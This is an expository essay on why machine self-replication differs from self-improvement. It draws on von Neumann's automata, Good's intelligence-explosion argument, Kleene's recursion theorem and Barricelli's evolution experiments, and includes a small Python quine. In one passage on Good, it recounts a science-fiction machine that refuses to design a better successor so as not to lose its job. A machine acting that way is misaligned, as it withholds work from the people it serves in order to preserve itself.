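# Machine self-replication and machine self-improvement: why copying is not getting better

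## Copying, building and improving: the separate questions

In self-replication, a machine produces another machine of the same design that can also replicate itself. In self-improvement, a machine produces a more capable version of itself, either by altering itself or by building a successor. A machine may be able to do either without the other, though writers on intelligent machines often treat the two as the same. They are easy to confuse because each process can build on its own results: a copy can make copies, and a better designer can design a better one still.

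Suppose a workshop has a machine that cuts gears accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, and the machine builds a hundred exact copies of itself. The workshop can now cut about a hundred times as many gears a day, but no more accurately, so the copies don't help a watchmaker who needs gears accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. In another workshop, a machine of the same model builds one successor that can cut that accurately. This workshop makes few extra gears, but it can now supply the watchmaker. The first workshop has increased its number of machines and the volume of work they do, while the second has increased capability, meaning what a machine can do and how hard its tasks can be.

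The number of machines does matter. A hundred machines may finish in a week a job that would take one machine two years, and if that job is research into better machines, copying may contribute to improvement. But that depends on what the copies are doing, and it needs a separate argument.

### Von Neumann's five questions

The mathematical theory of self-replicating machines begins with the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he started work on a general theory of automata, machines that run on their own internal instructions, which he meant to cover organisms as well as computers. He tried out his ideas on a small group of friends in Princeton in June 1948, spoke at a symposium in Pasadena that September, and gave five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In the fall of 1952 he began a longer manuscript, which he worked on for about a year. Claude Shannon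 wrote in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) that the subject took up a considerable part of von Neumann's last years. Von Neumann died in 1957 with the lectures unedited and the manuscript unfinished. Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on computers, edited and completed both, and they appeared as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

The manuscript opens with five questions, which in plain words are these:

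- (A) Logical universality: when can a class of automata carry out every logical operation that finite means can carry out at all?
- (B) Constructibility: can one automaton build another out of defined raw materials, and which automata can a given one build?
- (C) Construction-universality: can some single automaton build every other automaton?
- (D) Self-reproduction: can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and can it do further work besides, such as building some other prescribed machine?
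- (E) Evolution: can the building of automata by automata progress from simpler types to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient ones?

Question (D) is about self-reproduction, and question (E) is about progress towards more complicated and more efficient machines. Answering yes to (D) does not settle (E), since an automaton that produces only exact copies of itself makes no progress.

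Alan Turing had already settled (A) in the 1930s with his theory of universal computing machines. Von Neumann promised affirmative answers to (B), (C) and (D), using a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine in a defined class from a description of it. He was much more guarded about (E), and his section on evolution is three paragraphs long. He wrote that the question needed a less ambiguous formulation, particularly of the word "efficiency", which he left undefined.

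In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann came to self-reproduction through a puzzle about progress, the subject of (E). Today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones, so living things must be able to produce something more complicated than themselves. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. Each observation seems to support a general law, and the two laws contradict each other. He resolved this by supposing a critical size, below which an automaton can build only simpler automata and above which it can build others "of equal or higher complexity". In that phrase, "equal" corresponds to (D) and "higher" to (E).

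*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, denies that von Neumann was trying to show how machines can reproduce. According to the notes, he wanted to find the threshold past which reproducing machines could also grow in complexity. The denial is too strong, because (D) is his own question and most of the manuscript is devoted to machinery for answering it. But the notes seem about right on why he cared about (D).

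### What "more capable" means

Question (E) needs a measure of progress, and von Neumann had the beginnings of one. He called it "complication", a concept he conceded was vague and unscientific, and meant by it "the potentiality to do things". He judged an object by "how involved its purposive operations are", not by how intricate it was. A smashed clock may well be more intricate than a working one, but it has almost no complication in this sense. "Capability" fits the idea better, because "complication" ordinarily suggests intricacy.

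Adding more copies makes no difference on this measure, so the hundred gear cutters rank no higher than one. Von Neumann made the same point about the stored instructions for building a machine, saying that two copies side by side are "in no sense of higher order" than one.

Surroundings do make a difference, however. Earlier in the same lectures, von Neumann said that one can assign a value to an automaton only in combination with the environment it has to face. A gear cutter that works to a hundredth of a millimetre but needs a dust-free room is an improvement in a laboratory but impractical on a building site. Anyone who reports that a machine has improved should therefore specify the tasks and the setting.

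He did not always use his own definition. To estimate the critical size, he used the number of elementary parts instead, which he called the crudest possible standard, and guessed that the threshold was in the millions. Extra parts often bring extra abilities, but not always, and a redesign can do more with fewer parts. Abilities are also harder to count than parts, which probably helps explain why (D) received an exact treatment and (E) did not.

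### Good's argument from design

The best-known argument that machines will improve themselves owes nothing to self-replication. It comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician then working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper of 1959, but the version that later writers quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up a few sentences, and with one unstated step written in it runs as follows:

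1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines".
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could repeat the step. (Good leaves this to the reader.)
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

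Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In step 3, "better" could mean better than anything humans can design or better than the machine doing the designing. The second does not obviously follow from the first. It does follow if people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it was the best they could do, because a machine that can improve on their best design can then improve on its own. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and the third, as long as each one designs the best successor it can and a better designer's best design is always better.

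An explosion does not follow from Good's stated premises, though he wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of capability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires recursive self-improvement, in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, and this effect must outweigh whatever makes further gains harder to find. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that is evidence against his timing, not his argument.

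None of the five steps involves copying. If each machine replaces the one before, the number of machines can stay at one throughout. Good even describes a machine that improves without building a successor. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that this was no great obstacle, because the machine could still improve "out of all recognition" by adding new equipment to itself bit by bit.

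Good's disagreement with B. V. Bowden shows the same difference. Bowden argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make "by the usual method". This is a reasonable argument about how to add one more mind of ordinary ability, and Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Bowden's comparison leaves out what the ultraintelligent machine could then design.

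Replication might enter the argument at one step, building the machine from its design. A universal constructor could build it, but so could an ordinary factory with human staff, and the argument holds either way.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument and restates it as a process in which "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". The argument depends entirely on each machine being more intelligent than its maker. If each machine only made an exact copy of itself, no number of generations would produce an intelligence explosion. The word "generation" comes from breeding and can lead readers to picture a growing population of offspring instead.

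### Three kinds of replicator

In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, the artificial-life researchers Taylor and Dorin (2020) traced the idea of self-replicating machines from the late seventeenth century to the early 1960s and found people pursuing three different things under that name. Their opening chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, labels them. A standard-replicator only builds faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator's offspring can differ from it and pass on those differences, so natural selection can make later generations better adapted, smarter or more complex. A maker-replicator manufactures other goods as well as copies of itself.

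The second and third projects have conflicting aims. People who work on evo-replicators hope for abilities that no designer put in, while those who work on maker-replicators want a controllable factory and generally regard evolution as a hazard that good design should exclude. Von Neumann's machine, which Taylor and Dorin class as an "evo-maker-replicator", could manufacture a wide range of products and could also, in principle, evolve.

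An early proposal for maker-replicators illustrates how machines could multiply without improving. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes the schemes of John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who in 1833 proposed to free everyone from work with a small set of simple machines. The machines would make their own moulds and more machines like themselves, and Etzler based his finances on a tenfold increase every year. At that rate, one machine would become a thousand in three years, all doing exactly what the first did. Etzler was writing a quarter of a century before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and his scheme did not allow for the possibility that the machines might mutate and evolve.

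The vocabulary is less settled than these labels suggest. Some researchers use "replication" for perfect copying and "reproduction" for copying with variation, while *Self-Reproducing Machines* treats the words as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives the biologist Richard Dawkins's definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include a page on a photocopier, even though the page builds nothing. In 1949, von Neumann was concerned that growing crystals would count as self-reproducing because they reproduce their own structure, so he suggested that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. If one follows him, (D) already contains some of the raw material for (E), but inheritable changes can also make a machine worse.

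Taylor and Dorin treat self-designing machines, which work out a better design and then build it, as separate from the three kinds. In their closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, they find the idea in early science fiction and in recent worries about AI, but say they know of no serious scientific investigation of it. They wrote this in 2020, before programs that search for better versions of their own code became an active area of research. Good's machine falls outside their classification because it need not replicate.

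Replication and improvement can each be present or absent, and all four combinations have examples.

| | Does not improve | Improves |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not replicate** | A machine tool that cuts parts simpler than itself | Good's machine, adding new equipment to itself |
| **Replicates** | Etzler's machines, multiplying tenfold a year | Living organisms, growing more elaborate over many generations |

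No single organism improves itself by having offspring, and most offspring are about as capable as their parents. The line of descent does change slowly, but copying alone cannot explain why it should improve. Von Neumann took the history of life as evidence that machines might also improve over generations. He also thought that biologists understood too little about how organisms work for the example to help much, so he turned to automata that he could specify completely.

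## How a universal constructor copies itself, and why the copy is no better

The machines in von Neumann's first four Illinois lectures all produced something unlike themselves. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in the 1930s, writes symbols on a tape rather than building another Turing machine. In the fifth lecture, von Neumann turned to machines that build things from the same kinds of parts they are made of. He imagined such a machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of loose parts, picking some up and joining them together.

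Von Neumann thought ten to fifteen kinds of part would be enough. In Princeton the year before, he had described eight: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that shortens when stimulated, and two organs for welding and cutting. He saw no rigorous way to choose the list. If the parts were as elaborate as living organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were as small as atoms, the problem would become one of chemistry. He ignored fuel and energy in this first attempt. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

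The design has three working machines and a description. The description is a chain of girders that spells out a binary code, with a side girder for each "one" and a bare joint for each "zero". Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The working machines are these:

- A, the universal constructor, takes φ(X), gradually uses it up, and builds X from the parts floating nearby.
- B, the copier, takes any description, uses it up, and makes two copies of it.
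- C, the controller, switches B and A on in turn, ties the new machine to a description, and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three can reproduce on its own. If A gets φ(A), it builds a second A but uses up the description, and then neither A can build anything.

### One cycle, line by line

Let M stand for the whole machine, A + B + C. Self-reproduction is what happens when the description attached to M is φ(M). In von Neumann's version the cycle has four lines:

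1. M + φ(M) is the starting point.
2. B uses up the description and makes two copies, leaving M + φ(M) + φ(M).
3. A uses up one copy and builds a new machine, leaving M + M + φ(M).
4. C ties the new machine to the remaining description and cuts it loose, leaving M on its own and, separately, M + φ(M).

Von Neumann concluded that self-reproduction had taken place, and in a sense it had. But the parent no longer has a description, so of the two machines, only the offspring can reproduce. After ten cycles there would be eleven machines, and still only one could reproduce.

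Burks noticed the problem when he edited the lectures, and added a note in brackets. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one:

| Step | Machines M | Descriptions φ(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| B uses up the description and makes three copies | 1 | 3 |
| A uses up one copy and builds a machine | 2 | 2 |
| C ties one description to the new machine and cuts it loose | 2 | 2 |

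Both machines now have a description. If every machine repeats the cycle and there are enough parts, after ten cycles there will be 1,024 machines that can copy themselves.

In the manuscript that he began in 1952, von Neumann avoided the difficulty in another way. There, A reads the description without using it up, so B only has to make one new copy. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, writes out this version in symbols. With φ for the description, the work of A and B is:

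A + φ(X) → A + φ(X) + X

B + φ(X) → B + φ(X) + φ(X)

When C coordinates the two and X is M itself, the result is:

M + φ(M) → {M + φ(M)} + {M + φ(M)}

The substitution can look circular, because C appears in the machine that C helps to build. Von Neumann replied that he had defined A and B before mentioning this X, and had defined C for any X, so he was free to choose an X that contained all three.

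A must also be able to build M, a condition Sayama calls "by no means trivial". Lano (2023), in *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine*, gives a simple case where this fails. He designed a toy builder made of small cubes that can make any flat strip two cubes wide, but it can't build itself because it isn't a flat strip. Lano had to add a second machine, an assembler, to join strips into solid machines. He plans for the builder and the assembler to make each other's parts as well as their own.

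The manuscript also replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states. A machine builds something by putting the cells of an empty region into the right states. The new machine has to stay inactive during construction, because it could ruin the rest of the work if it started early, so the parent sends it a starting signal at the end. A parent that reproduces repeatedly must also change the address at which it builds, or it will try to build its second offspring on top of the first. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *From Idea to Reality*, one machine and its description would fill about 200,000 cells, and no one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

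### Why the description has two uses

According to an old argument, no machine can copy itself, because a builder must contain a complete plan of the machine it builds and so must be more complicated than that machine, whereas a copy is exactly as complicated as the original.

In von Neumann's scheme, a machine's description takes up more cells than the machine itself. For a machine in a rectangle of α by β cells, the description lists one number for every cell and six more for size and position, with commas between them and a period at the end, so it takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine in a rectangle of 100 by 80 has at most 8,000 cells, but its description needs at least 16,012, so the description can't fit inside the machine. If the description also had to describe itself, it would need to be longer still, and so on without end.

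Von Neumann's solution was to have the description, φ(M), cover only M and not itself. It is attached to the outside of M. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. B has a fixed size but can copy a chain of any length, so the old argument fails. Von Neumann called copying "the decisive step". *From Idea to Reality* compares the design to an enormous Lego kit that can both follow and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

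Von Neumann considered a machine tool that would search over an object, list its parts and connections, and build another. If a machine tried to copy itself this way, the inspection could change it, because a working machine reacts when probed. A description stored in a chain of inert girders doesn't change when it is read. He also thought it very likely that any method of copying an automaton without a description would run into logical paradoxes, though he didn't prove this.

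### Where an improvement would have to come from

At the end of a cycle, the offspring is M + φ(M), as the parent was at the beginning. They have the same parts and instructions, so the parent could have built anything the offspring can build.

No step in the cycle could have made the offspring better. A builds what the description specifies. B copies whatever chain it gets without regard to its meaning, so it cannot correct a flaw in the description. C only switches A and B on and handles the tying and cutting. Having described A and B, von Neumann conceded that he had not yet "made something more subtle and more involved" than he started with. A can build X only from a complete description of X, and that description is, on any reasonable view, as complex as X. He called B's two copies "in no sense of higher order" than one.

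Lano's toy builder shows the same thing on a small scale. It reads strings of the letters A and B, and the string AAB makes it assemble a piece out of normal blocks. The shape of the piece depends only on the order of the letters, so running the builder a thousand times on AAB gives a thousand identical pieces.

A universal constructor can still build a machine better than itself. If such a machine, N, lies within the class that A can build, A will build it when given φ(N). But someone or something must first find φ(N), just as someone must write a better book before a printing press can print it. Finding φ(N) is the work of design, and A, B and C do none of it. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes self-reproduction as "a special case of construction", the case where the constructor's tape holds its own description. Building a better machine is another special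 case, in which the tape holds the description of that machine.

In principle, M could find the tape for N by brute force. An engineer could attach a counter that produces every binary chain in turn, and let A build whatever each chain describes. The counter would eventually reach φ(N), because φ(N) is a finite chain. But the number of chains doubles with every extra digit. There are about 10³⁰ chains of 100 digits, and the description of a machine with millions of parts would be far longer. The larger problem is that when A finally built N, nothing in M would detect that N was better than the junk before it. The search needs an evaluator to decide whether one version is better than another, and universal construction does not provide one.

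### Programs that print themselves

A quine, a program that prints its own complete text, is a close parallel in programming. The obvious way to write one fails for the same reason that a machine can't contain its own full description. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out that a command of the form "print Q" is longer than Q, so it never prints all of itself.

Lecture notes from San José State University illustrate the same solution with an English sentence, along these lines: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows the instruction writes the whole line again. The quoted phrase is the description, which appears once without quotation marks, as an instruction to follow, and once inside them, as text to preserve. Sayama considers this technique "exactly the same" as von Neumann's.

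A short example in the programming language Python makes it easier to see what copying lacks:

```
depth = 3
s = 'depth = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (depth, s))'
print(s % (depth, s))
```

The second line stores a template called s. The third line fills in the template's two blanks, %d with the number 3 and %r with the template itself in quotation marks, and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The output is the same three lines, character for character. Running the output as a program prints them again, and depth is 3 in every generation.

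### Kleene's recursion theorem

Quines are one case of a much more general result, the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Write e(x) for the output of program e on input x. The theorem says that for any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program e such that

e(x) = f(e, x) for every x.

If something can be computed from a program's text and an input, then some program computes it from its own text and that input. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare presents this as a way for a program to obtain its own code, even when the programming language has no built-in command for it.

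The proof takes only a few lines. In *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) it turns on a single definition, e = S(p, p), and in full it goes as follows:

1. Let S(p, q) be the program that results from fixing the first input of a two-input program p at the value q. Then S(p, q), run on x, gives p(q, x). Producing S(p, q) is a mechanical piece of text editing.
2. Let p be the program that, on inputs y and x, computes f(S(y, y), x).
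3. Let e be S(p, p).
4. Then e(x) = p(p, x) = f(S(p, p), x) = f(e, x).

The text of p is both the program that runs in S(p, p) and the data that the program works on. The description φ(M) also has two uses.

The simplest choice is f(p, x) = p, which gives a program that prints itself. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) includes this example and a program that recognises itself, printing 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) begins a long survey of the theorem's uses with self-reproducing Turing machines.

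Copying is the case where f leaves the text unchanged, but it is easy to write an f that changes it. If "depth" is replaced with "depth + 1" inside the brackets of the Python program above, once in the template and once in the last line, the program prints a successor in which depth is 4. That program prints one in which depth is 5, and so on without end. Each program differs from its parent in a systematic and heritable way.

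The copy may not be an improvement. Suppose a longer version of the program also plays chess, and depth is the number of moves it looks ahead. Looking further ahead usually makes for better play, but each extra move makes the search take many times longer. In a game with a clock, the program at depth 5 might beat its parent, while the one at depth 9 might lose every game on time. The rule "add one" increases the depth whether or not the program plays better as a result.

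A third version could play a match between depth 3 and depth 4 under the time limit and print whichever program won more games. The match would serve as an evaluator, so this version might well produce a better successor. All three versions have the same access to their own text and differ only in f, which Kleene's theorem takes as given. The theorem guarantees a program that applies f to its own text, whether or not f is good at finding better programs.

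A variant due to the logician Hartley Rogers bears more directly on improvement. For any computable rule f that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is some program e such that e and f(e) give the same outputs on the same inputs. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) illustrates this with a list of numbered programs and the rule "add one to the number". Although no number equals its successor, two neighbouring programs somewhere in the list compute the same function.

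Therefore, no mechanical rewriting rule can extend what every program can compute, because each rule leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. This limit is weaker than it sounds, since that program may be one that nobody wanted to improve. A rule might also still make every program faster, because the theorem concerns only which outputs go with which inputs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement, treats quines and von Neumann's automaton alike as direct consequences of Kleene's theorem. For the automaton, it defines f(x) as the procedure that constructs a machine from the description x. The logical parallel is sound, and the connection with self-improvement is reasonable up to a point, since a system needs access to its own code to revise it. But the theorem guarantees only that access, and it applies equally to a system that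 makes itself worse.

Sayama distinguishes building from printing. A constructor must be made of the same parts it works on and obey the same physical rules, whereas a program can be separate from the symbols it prints. So von Neumann had to show that construction is possible in a particular medium, which doesn't follow from a theorem about programs. A quine also stops once it has printed its text, and the text does nothing until someone runs it, but a newly built constructor starts building in turn. Replication therefore continues, though each round has the same result.

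### The critical size

Von Neumann presented the design as a way out of his puzzle about organisms and machine tools. He said that above the critical size, synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", meaning that each automaton produces others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". "Explosive" here describes growing complexity from one generation to the next, not a growing population.

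He had some support for this in the design itself. Let D be any further machine, say a gear cutter, and attach to M a description of the two together. Then

M + φ(M + D) → (M + D) + φ(M + D),

leaving aside what happens to the parent. The offspring has a gear cutter and the parent has none. It contains more parts than its parent and can do something that its parent can't. So the supposed law that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes is false, and one example is enough to refute it.

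In this example, complexity grows for only one generation. The offspring carries φ(M + D), so when it reproduces, it makes another M + D. Further growth would require someone to put a richer description on the tape. How much the first step achieved is also debatable. By von Neumann's own standard, a machine's description is as complex as the machine, and the parent had D's description from the start. If the tape counts as part of the parent, the parent did something useful by building a working device from a design it already had, but it didn't discover a new design.

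An engineer could apply the "add one" rule here and make growth endless by having the controller add one girder to the description in every cycle. Each machine would then be more complex than its parent, if complexity means the number of parts. But this growth is slow, since a machine of a million parts would need a million generations to double in size, and the extra girders may only get in the way. The offspring would have "higher potentialities" only if the additions were useful, and von Neumann didn't say how a machine would choose useful ones.

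His wording allows for all this. He said only that synthesis can become explosive if properly arranged, and he didn't specify the arrangement in the lecture. He added that none of it could leave "the realm of vague statement" until someone had defined complication correctly. He compared this to early physics, when people had to study simple mechanical and thermodynamic systems for a long time before they could extract the right concepts of energy and entropy.

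The definition was still missing three years later. Early in his 1952 manuscript, he wrote that he could prove certain constructions exist, but not that they are in any sense optimal, because the theory of automata lacked the necessary quantitative concepts. That helps to explain why he left "efficiency" undefined in question (E), on evolution. Without a definition, nobody can say whether a line of machines has become more efficient, let alone prove that it must.

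The three paragraphs on question (E) contain one suggestion for how a machine might revise its own design. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding logical devices that would alter parts of the description in response to stimuli the machine had received. Its offspring would then inherit the effects of its experience. He considered this a step in the right direction, but thought it needed "very considerable additional analyses and elaborations" to become relevant. He gave no rule for deciding which alterations to make. He also noted that his machines could come into conflict with one another, as organisms do under natural selection, and said that the conditions under which this could drive evolution deserved study.

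### What problem was von Neumann solving?

Readers of von Neumann disagree about whether self-reproduction was his goal or only a means to another goal. Burks takes it as the goal. He writes that von Neumann "posed and essentially solved" the problem of finding a logical organisation that is sufficient for an automaton to reproduce itself.

This framing raises the question of what should count as self-reproduction. Burks considers a grid in which a cell switches to state "one" whenever any of its neighbours is in state "one". A single cell in that state "reproduces itself" all over the grid, but this is trivial and doesn't need von Neumann's construction. Burks concludes that a self-reproducing automaton must have some minimal complexity, so he requires that it also be a Turing machine.

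Burks's requirement doesn't rule out trivial self-reproduction, according to McMullin in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*. In 1973 Gabor Herman described cells that spread as a crystal does but also contain the working head of a universal Turing machine. They meet the requirement, but their reproduction is still trivial. In 1984 Christopher Langton proposed a different test, that the automaton must copy a description and decode it in separate processes. Von Neumann's design passes, but so does a small loop Langton designed, which McMullin thinks is clearly trivial too, though he puts a question mark after "clearly".

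McMullin believes these attempts started from the wrong problem. He thinks von Neumann wanted to know how machines can construct machines more complex than themselves "in a general and open-ended way". A solution would be a class of constructing machines, from simple to very complex, in which changes to the descriptions lead from any one to the others. McMullin adds "for good measure" that every machine in the class should be able to reproduce itself, which he calls "necessary (not sufficient)" for Darwinian selection.

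Von Neumann's design supplies a whole class of self-reproducing machines. For any machine D that the constructor A can build, M + D with the description φ(M + D) will reproduce, whether D is a gear cutter or a computer. The core M stays the same, and only the part of the description that specifies D has to change. This is a real achievement, and it makes the design more than a copying machine. *From Idea to Reality* quotes a similar point that the physicist Freeman Dyson made about life in 1979. He wrote that as organisms evolve from simple to complex, the basic biochemical machinery needs no redesign, because it is enough to modify and extend the genetic instructions. But von Neumann's design shows only that a route from simple machines to complex ones exists, not whether any line of machines will follow it.

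McMullin's reading seems the better account of von Neumann's motives. Von Neumann opens the main argument of his fifth lecture with the puzzle about complexity, and he describes the history of life as "one degree better than self-reproduction", which would be an odd phrase from someone whose goal was self-reproduction. *From Idea to Reality* likewise describes self-reproduction and evolution as his means of getting complex automata that could solve real problems. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, also finds McMullin's history of the confusion enlightening, and notes that McMullin calls it the "von Neumann Myth".

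However, Burks has a good case about what von Neumann worked out, since the manuscript covers construction and self-reproduction in far more detail than evolution. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of later work, refers to von Neumann's "solutions or partial solutions" to the problems of self-reproduction and complexity, which seems fair. The disagreement makes little difference to whether replication brings improvement. Burks thinks von Neumann solved a problem about copying, while McMullin thinks he solved part of a problem about growth, which required copying among other things.

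Von Neumann included the ability to undergo inheritable mutations in his definition of self-reproduction, which gives people who conflate replication with improvement one strong argument. By that definition, every self-reproducing machine can have offspring that differ from it and pass the difference on, so such machines can evolve. But the definition doesn't specify whether the changes will be improvements, and in the same lecture von Neumann remarked that a random mutation would most probably be lethal.

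## What random changes in the description do

Where a random change falls determines whether it stops a line of machines. In his fifth lecture, von Neumann worked through the possibilities for a machine M + D, made up of the constructor A, the copier B, the controller C and some further device D, such as a gear cutter. The machine carries the description φ(M + D). He defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in this system.

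A change in A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing. C might start the copier at the wrong time, for example, or fail to cut the offspring loose. A change in the description of A, B or C does the parent no harm, since its own working parts are intact, but the offspring comes out wrong and is sterile. A change in the description of D has a different result:

M + D + φ(M + D′) → (M + D′) + φ(M + D′),

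again leaving aside what happens to the parent. The offspring has an altered device, D′, and a matching description, so its own offspring will have D′ too. Von Neumann called this "the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation". In his 1952 manuscript he found much the same pattern for machines on the grid, and thought it quite close to the pattern in nature.

He didn't discuss changes to the working D, but the design implies that offspring would not inherit them, because A builds from a description that still specifies the original D. If a machine's gear cutter goes blunt with use, its offspring will still have sharp cutters, and if an accident makes the cutter more accurate, the offspring won't inherit that improvement either.

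Nothing in the process makes D′ better than D, since the change is random and neither A nor B tests what it handles. Most changes to one girder in the description of a gear cutter would probably make the cutter work badly or not at all. A machine with a broken cutter still reproduces as well as its parent did, because A, B and C don't use the cutter. A change in D can therefore pass to later generations without stopping reproduction, but successful reproduction doesn't show that D works.

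In *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, Yinusa and Nehaniv (2011) simulated von Neumann's grid on a computer, altered several points on a self-reproducing machine's tape, and followed the effects over later generations. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* reports that some alterations stopped reproduction or produced offspring that could not survive, some made no difference and passed to the offspring, and some made a line of machines more complex. Because Yinusa and Nehaniv designed the alterations themselves, the experiment confirms that a line can inherit greater complexity but does not show that random errors will produce it.

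### How much copying error a line can stand

Let u be the chance that B gets any one digit of the description wrong, and let L be the number of digits. If the errors are independent, the chance of an exact copy is

(1 − u)^L.

If a copier makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 digits, the chance that it copies a 10,000-digit description exactly is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. Nearly two thirds of the copies would contain at least one error. If the description were 100,000 digits long, only about one copy in 22,000 would be exact. A machine above von Neumann's critical size, with its millions of parts, would need an even longer description.

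Errors supply the variation that evolution needs, but they also damage good designs that a line already has. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a description can be before the damage wins, a limit now known as the error threshold. Suppose that one variant is the best reproducer in a population, and let σ be its advantage, the number of offspring it leaves for each one that an average competitor leaves. Only a fraction (1 − u)^L of its offspring are exact copies. The variant can therefore hold its place only if

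σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − u) is very close to u when u is small, gives the threshold:

L < ln(σ)/u, roughly.

If the best variant leaves twice as many offspring as its competitors and u is 0.0001, the limit is 0.693/0.0001, or about 6,900 digits. At 10,000 digits, only about 37% of its copies would be free of errors, and the variant would die out because 2 × 0.37 is 0.74, which is less than 1. The calculation ignores the rare errors that restore the original, and L should count only digits where a change does harm. The limit depends much more on copying accuracy than on the variant's advantage. Raising σ from 2 to 10 increases the limit to about 23,000 digits, while making the copier ten times as accurate increases it to about 69,000.

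The gear cutter is more vulnerable because it contributes nothing to reproduction. A machine with an excellent cutter has no more offspring than a machine with a broken one, so σ is 1, ln(σ) is 0, and no description is short enough to be safe. Suppose the cutter's description takes up 1,000 digits and u is again 0.0001. After ten generations, about 37 percent of the machines that can still reproduce will have the original description of the cutter, and after fifty generations fewer than 1 percent will. A few of the altered cutters may be better than the original, but selection doesn't favour them, and over the generations the cutters tend to stop working.

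### Barricelli's numbers

Even when better reproducers leave more descendants, the available variants may be too limited for much progress. Nils Aall Barricelli, a physics lecturer at the University of Oslo, ran into this problem in some of the earliest experiments on artificial evolution. He did the first ones by hand on squared paper, before he got access in 1953 to the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

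In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), Barricelli describes writing a few whole numbers in the top row of squares, leaving the rest blank, and working out each later row, or generation, from the one above. A positive number m produced a copy m squares to the right, and a negative number −m produced one m squares to the left. If two numbers landed on the same square, he added them and subtracted whatever number stood directly above that square. For example, if 3 and −1 collided below a 4, the result was 3 − 1 − 4 = −2. The −2 was a heritable mutation because it would then produce more −2s, each two squares further left.

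Barricelli's numbers reproduced and mutated, and those less suited to the rules gradually disappeared. He accepted that this was Darwinian adaptation, but saw that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would never become "anything more complex than plain numbers". A mutation could only change a number's value, such as from 3 to −2, without giving it a new part.

He thought genes had the same limitation. If a gene can exist in only n forms, evolution can produce nothing better than the best of those n, and for most of the genes he considered, n seemed to be two. Starting with something more complicated, such as an amoeba, didn't solve the problem, because the amoeba's capacity to evolve was part of what the theory had to explain. He had reached the same conclusion in a 1954 paper, which appeared in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026).

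Barricelli's solution came from symbiogenesis, the theory that cells began as partnerships between simpler self-reproducing things. A partnership of n genes with two forms each has 2^n possible varieties. Ten genes give 1,024, and each further gene doubles the number. So he changed the rules. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, a number could now reproduce only with the support of a "helper" number in a particular nearby square, and the helper determined where the copy went. Numbers could therefore keep reproducing only in groups. Such groups did form, and Barricelli called them symbioorganisms. He saw them mutate, exchange material, repair damage and act as parasites on one another. When he set successful groups from different runs against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. (He later tried to evolve groups that could play a game.)

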